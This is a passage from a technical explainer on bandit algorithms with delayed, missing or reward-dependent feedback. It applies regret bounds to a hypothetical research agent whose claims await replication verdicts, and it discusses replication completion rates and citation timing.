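The faster agent loses more in total but less per claim, and it produces far more successful research. The first tenfold increase in speed brings the switch to the best strategy forward by 461 days. The second brings it forward by only 56 days, and no increase can cut the wait below 180 days. At about 65 claims a day, the agent spends as long submitting the claims it needs to test as it does waiting for verdicts. Above that speed, waiting for verdicts takes longer.

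Quicker replication helps a faster agent more. Cutting the wait from 180 days to 90 would save the slower agent 162 successes, or 13% of its regret. For the agent that makes 200 claims a day, the same cut would save 1,620 successes, or 37% of its regret.

The table also assumes that replicators keep up with the agent, which would cost ten times as much. If they could still handle only 20 claims a day and picked them at random, the agent making 200 claims a day would need 640 days to submit enough claims. It would drop the inferior strategies on day 820, compared with day 705 for the slower agent. The faster agent would take longer because the method requires more evidence when more claims are at stake. Without more replication, the extra speed produces more claims but doesn't help the agent learn which strategy to use.

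### When verdicts are wrong

The effect of replication errors on the gap follows from a short formula. Let p be the share of a strategy's claims that are sound, a the chance that an unsound claim passes replication, and b the chance that a sound one fails. The observed success rate is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

The errors therefore shrink the gap between strategies to 1 − a − b times its true size. If both error rates are 20%, this factor is 0.6, so the best strategy appears to succeed 56% of the time instead of 60%, while the others stay at 50%. The agent then needs 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many verdicts.

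At 20 claims a day, the agent would need 1,459 days to submit enough claims and would drop the inferior strategies on day 1,639, with about six months left. It would lose about 2,950 sound claims instead of 1,270. Errors at this rate cause the loss of about five times as many sound claims as the 180-day wait does.

One-sided errors have a similar effect. A replicator that wrongly failed four of 14 sound results, as GPT-5 seems to have done in the ReplicatorBench tests, would multiply the gap by 0.71 and roughly double the number of verdicts needed.

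The choice between quick and careful checks therefore depends on how many claims the agent makes per day. Suppose it can use either a next-day check with 20% false positive and false negative rates or a perfect replication that takes 180 days. An agent that makes 20 claims a day would drop its inferior strategies on day 705 with the replications and on day 1,460 with the quick checks. At 200 claims a day, it would drop them on day 244 with the replications and on day 179 with the quick checks, because the faster agent can make up for the errors by checking more claims.

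This works only if the error rates are the same for every strategy. Suppose one inferior strategy relies on a flawed dataset that the replicators also use. If its unsound claims passed 32% of the time instead of 20%, it would look exactly as good as the best strategy. If those claims passed any more often, the agent would learn to prefer the inferior strategy and would lose a tenth of a sound claim per submission however long it ran.

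### Many related strategies

An agent may have many more than ten strategies to compare. If it makes ten yes-or-no choices about how to do its research, such as whether to use a large sample or whether to collect new data, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Testing each one separately, with 1,050 verdicts per combination, would take about 147 years for an agent that makes 20 claims a day. The agent therefore needs a way to use a verdict on one strategy as evidence about others.

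A linear bandit does this by assuming that each choice adds a fixed amount to the success rate or subtracts one. The learner then has to estimate only eleven numbers, a baseline and ten effects. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, proved that for n such numbers, regret is at most of the order

√(n T ln(KT)) + (the mean delay of the slowest strategy).

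The previous best bound multiplied the delay by n^(3/2), or about 36 for n = 11. For the invented agent, this gives a delay term of over 130,000, more than three times the number of claims the agent submits. The new delay term is 3,600 and does not grow with n if delays are unrelated to results. If they are related, a factor of √n is unavoidable.

The most efficient way to estimate the eleven numbers is to test a small, well-chosen set of strategies, but it may use some of them very rarely. With delayed verdicts, the learner can wait a long time for the last few results on a rarely used strategy. The proof had to deal with this problem, which arises only under delay. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour showed how to give every strategy in the set a reasonable share of the claims while losing only a constant factor in precision.

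The linear model may not fit research well, because research choices interact. A large sample is of little use if the measurement is invalid, for example, and a linear model leaves out such interactions unless someone adds them as extra features. A neural network can learn them from data. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints*, a 2025 paper on such learners, also finds that delay adds a separate term to regret, but that term grows with a measure of the problem's complexity raised to the power 3/2, much as in the older linear results. It may be possible to remove this factor for neural networks too, but the linear proof does not automatically apply to them.

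Other choices are matters of degree, such as how far a hypothesis departs from earlier findings. Lipschitz bandits cover these by assuming that similar strategies have similar success rates. The learner divides the range of strategies into regions, tests each region until it has enough verdicts, discards the poor ones, and repeats the process on smaller regions within the rest. *Lipschitz Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Liu, Kang and Lee, 2026) analyses this method for random delays and proves that it is close to the best possible. As with separate strategies, the delay adds a term that depends on a quantile of the delay. With a fixed delay of 3,600 rounds, this term is of the order of 3,600.

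*Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (Liu, Chen and Huang, 2026) analyzes the same algorithm under any pattern of delays fixed in advance and bounds the extra regret by roughly √D, where D is the total delay. For the invented agent, D is about 125 million rounds, counting each delay only up to the end of the five years, so √D is about 11,200. This is three times the figure for a steady delay, because the bound must also cover schedules that delay exactly the verdicts the learner needs to finish testing a region.

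## How much does the wait cost when the value of strategies changes?

If strategies can gain or lose value in any pattern, the guaranteed limit on how many successful replications the invented agent loses to a 180-day wait rises from about 324 to the order of 11,460. The larger figure covers the worst possible pattern of change. The loss is much smaller when changes are slow or rare.

Suppose the best strategy searches existing datasets for anomalies, and after two years the clear ones run out, so its replication rate falls from 60% to 45%. The agent keeps using it for 180 days, until the first verdict arrives on a claim made after the fall. It makes 3,600 claims in that time, and 180 fewer of them replicate than if it had used a strategy with a 50% replication rate. A strategy can also improve, for example when a better instrument makes its measurements more reliable, but an agent that has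 stopped using it will never notice.

A strategy can also lose value when researchers lose interest in the questions it is used on. If the reward weights each success by its importance, the strategy's expected reward then falls, even if its claims replicate as often as before.

### How fast attention moves

Citations give a rough idea of the speed of change. According to *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), an analysis by the US think tank IFP, a paper typically receives 2.5% of its citations in the first year after publication, 7.5% in the second and about 12% in each of the next three. A verdict that takes 180 days therefore arrives when the paper has received about 1% of its citations. A verdict that takes nearly four years, the mean lag of the cancer biology project, arrives when the paper has received about 31%.

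IFP estimated that, for a paper with 200 expected citations and a 20% chance of failing to replicate, a replication three years after publication is worth 36% more than spending the same money on new research. A replication after six years would be worth 29% less than the new research.

Stuart, in *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, objected that a paper's influence can outlast its direct citations, because later papers build on it and researchers cite those instead. Jordan Dworkin, who wrote the IFP analysis, replied that by then a single failed replication is unlikely to change a field built around the finding. Both agreed that it is better to replicate earlier. In Dworkin's model, replicating a paper with as many citations as a famous Alzheimer's study now suspected of fraud is worth 59 times its cost after three years, 39 times after five and 9 times after ten.

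These figures describe attention to single papers, which is only loosely related to the value of a whole strategy, but they suggest that a field's interests change over years. Such changes will often make a four-year verdict out of date, but will seldom affect a 180-day verdict.

### A separate learner for each pending claim

In 2002, Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich found a simple way to handle a fixed delay of d rounds in the adversarial setting, where payoffs can change in any way. The agent runs d + 1 separate learners and uses them in turn. Each learner receives the result of its previous choice before its next turn, so it works as if there were no delay.

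The price is that the learners share nothing. The invented agent would need 3,601 of them, and each would make about ten claims in five years, barely enough to try each strategy once. Without delay, a good learner's regret over n rounds with K strategies is of the order of √(Kn). For ten rounds and ten strategies that is 10, the most a learner could possibly lose. Adding up all 3,601 learners gives

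(d + 1) × √(K × T / (d + 1)) = √(d + 1) × √(KT) ≈ 60 × 604 ≈ 36,250,

almost as many as the 36,500 claims the agent makes. The delay multiplies the regret by 60.

Joulani and colleagues extended the method to varying delays and called it BOLD. A learner is busy until the verdict it is waiting for arrives. The agent uses any free learner for each new claim and creates another only when all are busy. The final number of learners is therefore one more than the largest number of claims ever pending at once, and this number of learners replaces d + 1 in the formula.

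Weinberger and Ordentlich proved that separate learners are as good as any method when the agent eventually finds out how every strategy would have done in each round. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether this was also true in the bandit setting, where the agent sees only the result of the strategy it chose.

### From multiplying to adding

*Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) uses a single learner that receives all the verdicts. The learner picks strategies at random, giving more probability to those that have done well. When a verdict arrives, it divides the result by the probability with which it chose that strategy, so that rarely chosen strategies get a fair estimate.

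The learner also has to change its strategy probabilities slowly. With a small enough step size, the probability of any strategy can grow by a factor of at most 1 + 1/d per round, and so by at most about 2.7 over the whole delay. The learner's probabilities when the verdict arrives are then still similar to those it had when it made the claim. This reduces the regret to the order of √((K + d)T), ignoring logarithms. This bound adds the number of strategies and the delay inside the square root, whereas BOLD's bound multiplies them.

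Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, proved a similar bound for any sequence of delays, without the learner knowing the delays in advance. Leaving out constants and a factor of √(ln K), which is about 1.5 for ten strategies, regret is at most of the order

√(KT) + √D,

where D is the total delay. For the invented agent, √(KT) is about 604. Counting every delay in full, even beyond the end of the five years, D is 3,600 × 36,500, or about 131 million, so √D is about 11,460.

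| Case | Delay term if values stay fixed | Delay term in the worst case (√D) |
|---|---|---|
| 180-day wait, five years | 324 | 11,460 |
| 90-day wait | 162 | 8,110 |
| One-day wait | 2 | 854 |
| 180-day wait, 50 years | 324 | 36,250 |
| 180-day wait, 200 claims a day | 3,240 | 114,600 |

When the values of strategies are fixed, the agent loses reward to the delay only once. When they change, in the worst case it keeps losing reward, because what it has learned may stop being true while it waits for the next verdicts. Halving the wait then reduces the delay term by only 29%. Testing more claims a day doesn't reduce the worst-case delay term per claim, which is the square root of the wait divided by the length of the project. For a 180-day wait and a five-year project, that is √(180 / 1,825) ≈ 0.31. Lowering it to 0.10 with the same wait would take a 49-year project.

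The constants weaken the guarantee further. Zimmert and Seldin's full bound is 4√(KT) + √(8D ln K), or about 50,000 for the invented agent. The agent makes only 36,500 claims in five years, so the theorem guarantees nothing over that period. With a one-day wait, the bound is about 6,100, a sixth of all claims.

### Why no method can avoid the loss

Regret of √(KT) is unavoidable even without delay. To show that the delay term is unavoidable too, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues adapted an argument by Weinberger and Ordentlich in which every strategy's payoff stays the same for d + 1 rounds and then changes. The agent sees no results from a block of d + 1 rounds until the block is over, so each block is in effect a single uninformed decision that covers d + 1 claims. The invented agent makes only about ten of these decisions in five years.

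Suppose further that, for each strategy and each block, a coin toss determines whether all of the strategy's claims replicate or none do. Whatever the agent does, it can expect half of its claims to replicate, or five blocks' worth out of ten. But the luckiest of the ten strategies will on average succeed in 7.4 blocks. The agent's expected regret is therefore 2.4 blocks, or about 8,600 claims. No algorithm can reduce this, because nobody can know in advance which strategy will be luckiest.

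### Milder kinds of change

Research strategies do not swing between total success and total failure every six months. If success rates always stay between 50% and 60%, regret over five years is at most 3,650, even with the worst possible choices. Regret in the coin-toss example then falls from 8,600 to about 860, which is still more than twice the 324 for fixed values but far below the worst-case bound.

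When values change, the best single strategy is also a weak standard of comparison. *Dynamic regret* compares the agent with one that always uses whichever strategy is best at the time. In the milder coin-toss example, the dynamic regret is about 1,800, because at almost any time some strategy has a 60% success rate, while the agent averages 55%.

*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) analyses occasional changes in the value of strategies when feedback isn't delayed. Ignoring logarithms, its method has a dynamic regret of √(KT(S + 1)), where S is the number of times a different strategy becomes the best. One such change raises the invented agent's regret from 604 to 854. Changes that leave the same strategy best don't count, so a gradual decline of every strategy at once would do little harm.

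Vernade, György and Mann (2020) point out in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* that every abrupt change adds another delay term to the regret. Suppose the invented agent's best strategy changes once, halfway through the project. Even if someone announced the change, the agent would have to explore and wait again, which would double its regret to about 2,500. Without an announcement, it would also keep using the old strategy for at least 180 more days and lose up to 360 further successes.

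If the best strategy changed every 180 days, each verdict would be out of date when it arrived, and the agent could learn nothing. Vernade and colleagues avoid this problem only by using early signals that arrive without delay. Even yearly changes would be too fast for the successive elimination agent, which needs 705 days to find the best strategy.

For steady drift, the closest result is for a related problem where the learner adjusts a numerical setting instead of choosing from a list. In *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization* (2023), the dynamic regret grows as √(dT) × (P + 1), where P is the total distance that the best setting moves. Delay increases the regret caused by drift because the best setting moves between a decision and its feedback. The guarantee needs an extra assumption about the delays, and it is not known whether it holds for arbitrary delays.

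The age of the evidence gives a simpler estimate for the invented agent. On day 705 it chooses a strategy using claims that are on average about 440 days old. With immediate verdicts, it would make this choice on day 525, using evidence about 260 days old. If the gap between two strategies shifts by four percentage points a year, the agent's estimate of the gap is off by about five points with the delay and three without it. Neither error would reverse a true gap of ten points, but the five-point error might reverse a gap of four.

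### Ignoring the slowest verdicts

A few extremely slow verdicts can make up most of D. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (2019) introduced the idea of skipping them. A skipped claim adds at most 1 to the regret, while waiting for its verdict can add tens of thousands of rounds to D. With skipping, the delay term is the number of skipped claims plus the square root of the total delay of the rest.

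Suppose reruns return a verdict the next day for 99% of claims and never return one for the other 1%. The 365 missing verdicts raise √D from about 850 to 2,700. Skipping them lowers the delay term to 365 + 850, or about 1,200.

The original method had to know each delay at the moment of choosing. Zimmert and Seldin removed this requirement. Their learner waits for every verdict at first, then skips a claim once its wait exceeds √(D / ln K), where D is the delay counted so far. In this example, the limit grows to about a month by the end of the project. The learner still uses verdicts that arrive after the limit. Skipping a claim only stops it from affecting how cautiously the learner updates its probabilities.

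Skipping doesn't help when all verdicts are equally slow. With the steady 180-day wait, there are no unusually long delays to leave out.

### Assuming fixed values until the verdicts disagree

An agent usually can't know in advance whether its strategies will keep their value. Schlisselberg and colleagues' algorithm starts with successive elimination, which suits strategies whose value stays fixed, but it occasionally retests dropped strategies in case one has improved.

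With ten strategies, a dropped strategy initially gets at least one claim in twenty. Each time a round of tests ends without a sign of improvement, the algorithm halves that share. If the strategy's results look much better than when the algorithm dropped it, the algorithm raises the share again, up to the initial level, and counts an alarm. After about 30 alarms for one strategy, it stops treating the values as fixed and switches permanently to the method of Zimmert and Seldin. It also switches if the results of the remaining strategies leave their expected range, or if the total loss is larger than fixed values could explain.

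The algorithm keeps the additive delay term of about 324 if values stay fixed. If values change, its regret is of the order of √(KT ln T) + √D, so the first term rises from 604 to about 1,960 and the second stays the same. Both guarantees are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

The practical benefit over five years is doubtful. The test for excessive loss triggers only when the loss exceeds 272 × √(KT ln T), which is about 530,000 for the invented agent, over 14 times the number of claims it makes. So only the other tests could detect a change, and their data also arrive 180 days late. A working version would need much smaller constants, probably chosen by simulation.

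Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Prudent-Banker*, take a different precaution. Their agent starts close to a trusted baseline, such as an established mix of strategies, and departs from it only when the verdicts show the baseline doing badly. The evidence must exceed an extra margin that allows for pending claims. This keeps the worst-case regret on the order of √T + √D, ignoring logarithms, while the regret relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of D. But the baseline must use every strategy at least occasionally, so an agent cannot get this protection for a single favourite strategy.

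### Following only a few claims

All these methods assume that someone eventually checks every claim. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, asked what happens if the agent can follow only C pending claims at a time, as it would if a laboratory had room for C replications. For a fixed delay, the best possible regret is of the order of

√(KT(1 + d/C) + dT ln K).

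Once C reaches about K / ln K, extra capacity no longer improves the order of the regret. For ten strategies, this threshold is between four and five claims, and the invented agent has 3,600 pending.

The method divides the claims into equal batches, uses one strategy per batch, and sends one randomly chosen claim from each batch for replication. With room for five replications, a batch has 900 claims and covers 45 days. The agent would get only about 40 verdicts in five years. At the price of the cancer studies, those replications would cost about $2 million instead of $1.9 billion.

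When delays vary, the method from Ryabchenko and colleagues needs more capacity by a factor of ln T, or room for about 46 claims in this example. One version randomly decides in advance how long to follow each claim. It follows most claims briefly and a few for a long time, so the learner still sees some slow verdicts and gives them more weight to make up for the ones it missed.

This result does not justify funding only 40 replications, because 40 verdicts spread over ten strategies give almost no information about which is best. They preserve the worst-case rate only because that rate already allows for very large losses, and with the published constants the bound is again far above 36,500. If strategies keep their value, the agent needs about 10,500 verdicts to find the best one, which would take over 1,300 years at 40 verdicts every five years.

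## What if successes and failures are reported at different speeds, or never?

If failures reach the agent sooner than successes, the better of two strategies can look worse. Suppose the agent submits 100 claims from each strategy, and A's claims replicate 60% of the time while B's replicate 50% of the time. Six months later, all 40 of A's failures have come back but only 30 of its 60 successes, so its observed replication rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%. All of B's verdicts are in, and its rate is 50%.

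A larger sample makes this worse. With 10,000 claims from each strategy, the rates would still be 43% and 50%, and the agent would be almost certain of the wrong ranking. Successive elimination would drop A permanently.

If the agent instead counts every missing verdict as a success, A gets 60 successes in 100 claims. This matches A's true rate here because every missing verdict on A is a success.

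Replication could easily produce such reward-dependent delays, in which the wait depends on the result. A rerun can fail at the first crash, but it has to run to the end to succeed. Failures could also take longer to report, because a failed replication may start a dispute, as it did when reviewers asked the cancer biology team to label a failure inconclusive. Which result arrives sooner may even differ between strategies.

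Lancewicki and colleagues simulated such a case with three strategies. Successes from the best strategy and failures from the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late, while all other results arrived immediately. UCB favoured the worse strategies at the start and never made up the loss. Ordinary successive elimination dropped the best strategy, so its loss grew until the simulation ended.

### Counting missing verdicts both ways

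Their remedy, optimistic-pessimistic successive elimination, calculates two success rates for each strategy. The optimistic rate counts every missing verdict as a success, and the pessimistic rate counts it as a failure. After allowing for chance, the agent drops a strategy only if its optimistic rate is below another strategy's pessimistic rate. In the example, A's rate lies between 30% and 60% and B's is 50%, so the agent keeps both.

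Missing failures make B's optimistic rate too high, and missing successes make A's pessimistic rate too low. The agent can therefore drop B only when the share of B's claims that are missing failures plus the share of A's claims that are missing successes is less than the gap of ten percentage points.

This is why the regret depends on the time by which nearly all verdicts are in. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that it is at most of the order

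(the sum of ln T / Δ) + ln K × (the time by which a fraction 1 − Δ/4 of verdicts has arrived),

where the time has to cover both the best strategy and the slowest of the others. For a gap of 0.10, the fraction is 97.5%. When delays are unrelated to results, any constant fraction, such as half, is enough.

Any learner has to depend to some extent on slow verdicts. Suppose that 45% of the claims from each strategy quickly come back as successes and 35% as failures, while the remaining 20% take three years. Three quarters of A's slow verdicts are successes, compared with one quarter of B's. A's true success rate is therefore 60% and B's is 50%, but for three years the data on the two strategies look the same, as they would if the rates were swapped. Lancewicki and colleagues used a similar pair of cases, one the swapped version of the other, to prove that every learner loses half the gap per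 claim during the wait in at least one of the two. With a 10-point gap and 20 claims a day, that is a loss of about 1,100 successful replications over three years.

### Comparing claims of the same age

Counting each missing verdict as both a success and a failure is too cautious when verdicts are only slow. If every verdict takes exactly 180 days and the invented agent spreads its claims evenly over ten strategies, 9.9% of each strategy's claims are still pending on the last day of the five years. Counting them both ways leaves 10.8 percentage points of uncertainty, which is more than the gap. The agent would never drop a strategy, so it would do no better than choosing at random.

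The agent can avoid this bias by ignoring every claim less than 180 days old, including those that already have a verdict. All the older claims have verdicts, so their average is unbiased, and the agent can drop the inferior strategies on day 705, as it could when delays were unrelated to results. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a confidence bound of this type, which counts only choices older than the longest possible delay. This method can't be used in the model that Lancewicki and colleagues analyse, because results in that model, unlike replication reports, don't identify the decision they belong to.

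The same remedy would prevent the reversal at month six if A's missing successes all arrived by month nine. But it works only if every verdict arrives by a deadline, and real projects leave many replications unfinished.

### What real completion rates allow

If successes and failures are equally likely to go missing, an agent can submit more claims until it has the 10,500 verdicts it needs. If the missing results could all be successes or all be failures, the agent can only place the success rate within a range, and submitting more claims won't narrow that range.

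| Replications | Share with a verdict | Claims needed if verdicts go missing at random | Width of the range if they may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE, replications started | 83% | 12,700 | 17 points |
| Cancer biology, experiments started | 66% | 16,000 | 34 points |
| Cancer biology, experiments planned | 26% | 40,500 | 74 points |

About half of the completed SCORE replications succeeded. Another 34 were started but not finished, and depending on how those would have turned out, the success rate for all the replications the teams started is between about 41% and 58%. That range is too wide to distinguish a strategy with a 60% success rate from one with a 50% rate. Even if the missing verdicts were a random selection, the optimistic-pessimistic method could not assume so, and it would need verdicts on at least 91% of claims before it could drop either strategy.

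A funder with limited money should therefore choose a small random sample of claims and finish nearly all of those replications, rather than start many and abandon some. Claims outside the sample don't bias the results, because the funder excluded them before anyone knew how they would turn out. Abandoned replications can, because someone might have stopped them based on how they were going. Automated reruns of claims with usable data and code come closest to the required completion rate.

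### Doing without verdicts on the best strategy

Lancewicki and colleagues left open whether a learner could avoid waiting for verdicts on the best strategy while still sharing the wait among the other strategies. Han (2026) showed in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* that it can, though with some extra logarithmic factors in the regret bound.

Han's algorithm, Balanced Historical Optimism, uses only the optimistic rates. For each strategy, it calculates the success rate with all missing verdicts counted as successes, then adds an allowance for chance that shrinks as the number of claims grows. The strategy's score is the lowest total calculated so far. The agent then picks the strategy with the fewest claims among those whose scores are within one chance allowance of the highest score.

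Counting missing verdicts as successes can raise a strategy's score but not lower it. Apart from bad luck, the best strategy's score therefore stays at or above its true rate of 60%, even if no verdict on it ever arrives. The other strategies' scores fall as their failures come in, and the agent can find the best strategy by dropping those whose scores fall far enough below the highest.

The agent might never learn how good that strategy is. In one of Han's examples, verdicts on the best strategy never arrive, and its true success rate could be either 75% or 100%. The data are the same in both cases, so no statistical method can distinguish them. Yet the algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically in both.

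Picking the least-used strategy lets the agent wait for results from several strategies at once. An agent that always used the leader could wait a full delay on one slow strategy, then another full delay on the next, as UCB can. Han's algorithm also never drops a strategy permanently. A leader may have a high score only because its failures haven't arrived yet, so a strategy that falls behind it might still be the best. The agent can return to that strategy when the leader's score falls.

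To state the guarantee, choose a number c below 1. Let h be the number of rounds after which, for every inferior strategy, failures that are still missing make up at most c × Δ of its claims. The regret is then at most of the order

(the sum of ln(KT) / Δ) / (1 − c)² + h × (ln h)² / (1 − c).

The agent doesn't need to know c or h, but the published constants are very large. With h = 3,600, the bound is billions of lost successes, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a project of 36,500 claims.

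The factor of 1/(1 − c)² comes from missing failures, which shrink the visible gap between strategies. If missing failures make up 5% of an inferior strategy's claims and the best strategy has none, the optimistic rates are 60% and 55%. This halves the gap, so the agent needs four times as many claims. The number rises from 10,500 to 42,000, which is more than the agent submits in five years. Han proved that no learner can avoid this inverse-square increase in general.

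### Why hidden failures do more harm than hidden successes

Han's algorithm counts every unreported outcome as a success. Hiding successes, even all of them, therefore doesn't change any of the agent's choices. Hiding the best strategy's failures is also harmless, but hiding an inferior strategy's failures can reverse the ranking.

Taking an ordinary average of the verdicts received has a different weakness. The table compares the two methods for strategies with true rates of 60% and 50%, using enough claims to make chance negligible.

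| Verdicts that never arrive | A and B, missing counted as successes | A and B, average of verdicts received |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% and 50% | 60% and 50% |
| Half of A's successes | 60% and 50% | 43% and 50% |
| Failures making up 12% of B's claims | 60% and 62% | 60% and 57% |
| Failures making up 20% of B's claims | 60% and 70% | 60% and 62.5% |
| A random 17% from each strategy | 66.8% and 58.5% | 60% and 50% |

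Counting missing verdicts as successes ranks the strategies wrongly once B's hidden failures exceed 10% of its claims, which is the gap between the two strategies' success rates. The ordinary average, which ignores missing verdicts, ranks them correctly until B's hidden failures reach 16.7% of its claims. Unlike the first method, it also fails when more than a third of A's successes are hidden. When verdicts go missing at random, both methods rank the strategies correctly, but counting missing verdicts as successes shrinks the gap to 8.3 points. The agent then needs about 45% more claims than with complete verdicts, compared with 20% more if it ignores the missing ones.

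The choice of method therefore depends on why verdicts are missing, which the agent can't learn from the verdicts alone. For a research agent, hidden failures are the greater worry. Some strategies may produce claims that are too vague or too expensive for anyone to test. Their optimistic success rate would stay at 100%, and Han's algorithm would keep choosing them. In one of Han's examples, one strategy has a true success rate of 50% but its failures are never reported, while another has a 75% success rate and all its verdicts are reported. The algorithm ends up choosing the worse strategy almost all the time.

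A designer can limit this by blocking the agent from submitting claims that replicators consider untestable. Although the learner counts pending claims as successes when it chooses a strategy, the designer should not reward the agent for them, because an untestable claim would then be the safest one to submit.

### The point at which no learner can succeed

Han also proved that no learner can do well in every case once the share of missing verdicts is as large as the gap. Suppose that, for each of the invented agent's ten strategies, 50% of claims come back as successes, 40% as failures and 10% never get a verdict. One strategy's missing claims would all have replicated, so its true success rate is 60%, while the other nine strategies' missing claims would all have failed, so their true rate is 50%.

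The agent sees the same data whichever strategy is best. Averaged over the ten possibilities for the best strategy, any agent loses 3,285 successes over five years, the same number it would lose by choosing at random. The loss grows in proportion to the number of claims, however long the project lasts.

Getting slightly more verdicts than this is not enough. For a gap of 12.5 points and a project of any length, Han constructed two cases in which more than 87.5% of the worse strategy's verdicts arrive immediately, yet any learner loses at least one success per 32 claims in at least one of them. Over 36,500 claims, that is about 1,140 lost successes.

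In SCORE, 17% of replications went unfinished, which is well above the threshold for a gap of ten points. But the theorem assumes the worst possible pattern of missing verdicts, and nobody knows whether the real pattern resembles it. Replicators could find out by finishing a random sample of the abandoned replications, however much time and money that takes. If those succeed about as often as the ones completed the first time, the agent can safely ignore the missing verdicts.

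### How Han's algorithm did in simulations

Han tested the algorithm on 59 patterns of slow and missing verdicts. It had lower regret than the optimistic-pessimistic method in 56 and tied in the other three. In every pattern where the best strategy had no verdicts reported, or only failures, the optimistic-pessimistic method did no better than spreading claims evenly. In the 24 patterns where the best strategy had only failures reported, ordinary successive elimination dropped it in every run.

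A simpler method, which uses the same scores but always picks the leader, did better than Han's in 40 of the 59 patterns. In separate tests with fixed delays, Han's algorithm came first only when there were at least 16 strategies and verdicts on the inferior ones took 2,048 rounds. The invented agent has ten strategies, so it might do better with the simpler method. Han also proposed a compromise, which follows the leader unless too many of its verdicts are missing and only then balances the claims. This compromise has the same worst-case guarantee, but Han didn't include it in the simulations.

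Another test used four programs that recognise handwritten digits, with the learner choosing which program to use. When every verdict eventually arrived, or when verdicts went missing regardless of whether the answer was right, a UCB method based on the average of received verdicts lost 6% to 15% as much as random choice, and Han's algorithm lost about 40% as much. Han's algorithm did better when the two best programs rarely or never had their correct answers confirmed. After 65,536 rounds, it had lost 19% as much as random choice, while the averaging method had lost 133% to 168% as much because it chose the worse programs more often.

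### When silence could mean failure

In the cases so far, the agent could tell which verdicts were missing. In some schemes, however, it hears only about successes. For example, if it receives a payment when a claim replicates and nothing otherwise, it can't tell whether an unpaid claim has failed or is still awaiting a verdict.

Online advertisers have this problem because a customer who decides not to buy sends no message. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of purchases came within an hour of the advertisement and about 13% came more than two weeks later. Averaging the reports received is useless here because every report is a success, so every strategy appears to succeed 100% of the time.

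Their solution assumes that the agent knows how long successes take to be reported, and that this is the same for every strategy. It estimates a strategy's success rate by dividing the successes reported so far by the number of claims, where each claim is weighted by the fraction of successes that would be reported by its age. Suppose 60 of a strategy's 100 claims are old enough for every success to have been reported, and the other 40 are old enough for half to have been. The 100 claims then count as 60 + 20 = 80. If the agent has seen 48 successes, the estimated rate is 48/80 = 60%.

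If the agent stops waiting at a deadline, it never counts the successes that arrive later. Vernade and colleagues proved that the problem is then as hard, in the long run, as one in which every success rate is multiplied by the share of successes that arrive in time. If that share is 83%, success rates of 60% and 50% become 49.8% and 41.5%. By their formula, telling these apart takes about 47% more claims than if every success arrived in time. If replicators also reported failures, and 17% of all verdicts went missing at random, 20% more would be enough.

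Each strategy may have its own unknown pattern of delays. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strategy whose claims always succeed, but whose successes are never reported, produces the same data as one whose claims always fail. To rule this out, the paper assumes that, m rounds after a claim, the chance that its result is still outstanding is at most 1/m^α, for some number α that the agent knows. Its algorithm, PatientBandits, adds an allowance to each strategy's score for successes that may still be on the way.

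In one simulation, the better of two strategies was also the slower. PatientBandits found it, while the method from Vernade and colleagues, which used the same delay pattern for both strategies, kept losing at a steady rate. But PatientBandits needs many claims. With α = 0.3, its extra allowance is still 25 percentage points after 1,000 claims from a strategy, and it takes about 21,700 claims to shrink to ten. Its guarantee also excludes a fixed wait of 180 days, because no results arrive during the first 3,600 rounds. Requiring replicators to report failures takes almost no effort and removes the ambiguity between failed and pending replications.

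### When the length of the wait is the result

Sometimes the delay itself is informative. For example, each day without a failure is evidence that a new battery lasts a long time. Schlisselberg and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the payoff is proportional to the delay.

Suppose batteries made by three methods last 100, 300 and 400 days. An agent looking for the longest life can't tell the 300-day and 400-day methods apart until day 300. An agent looking for the shortest life, perhaps for a sensor that should stop working soon after use, can start to identify the best method on day 100. The extra regret from delay therefore depends on the second-longest average wait when longer waits are better, and on the shortest average wait when shorter waits are better. Both can be far below the longest possible delay, which appears in the bound for general reward-dependent delays.

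This information is harder to use when a result for one strategy is also evidence about others, as in a linear bandit. Zhang, Wang and Luo (2025) explain in *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* that filling in a missing result with the lowest possible value doesn't always give a low estimate for a related strategy. If large samples help one strategy and hurt another, underestimating the first can mean overestimating the second. Their algorithm tests a small set of strategies and calculates the value of all the others from them. In each calculation, it uses the high or low estimate for a tested strategy depending on whether that strategy's value is added or subtracted.

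### Fast solutions in training

The same bias can affect the agent's own training. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write programs for 12 machine-learning competition tasks. Many programs ran in parallel, and the system updated the model as results came in, without waiting for the slower ones.

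On one text classification task, the model wrote programs that ran faster and faster. It settled on linear logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. A random forest, which is slower, scored 0.65, but slow programs often hit the time limit and produced fewer updates.

Yang and colleagues model the bias as follows. If the model chooses a type of program with probability π and each run takes time t, then a training period of length T yields about π × T / t results. A program that takes ten times as long therefore has a tenth of the influence on training. Their correction multiplies each update by the program's running time, which cancels t. In practice, they divide the running time by the batch average to avoid very large updates.

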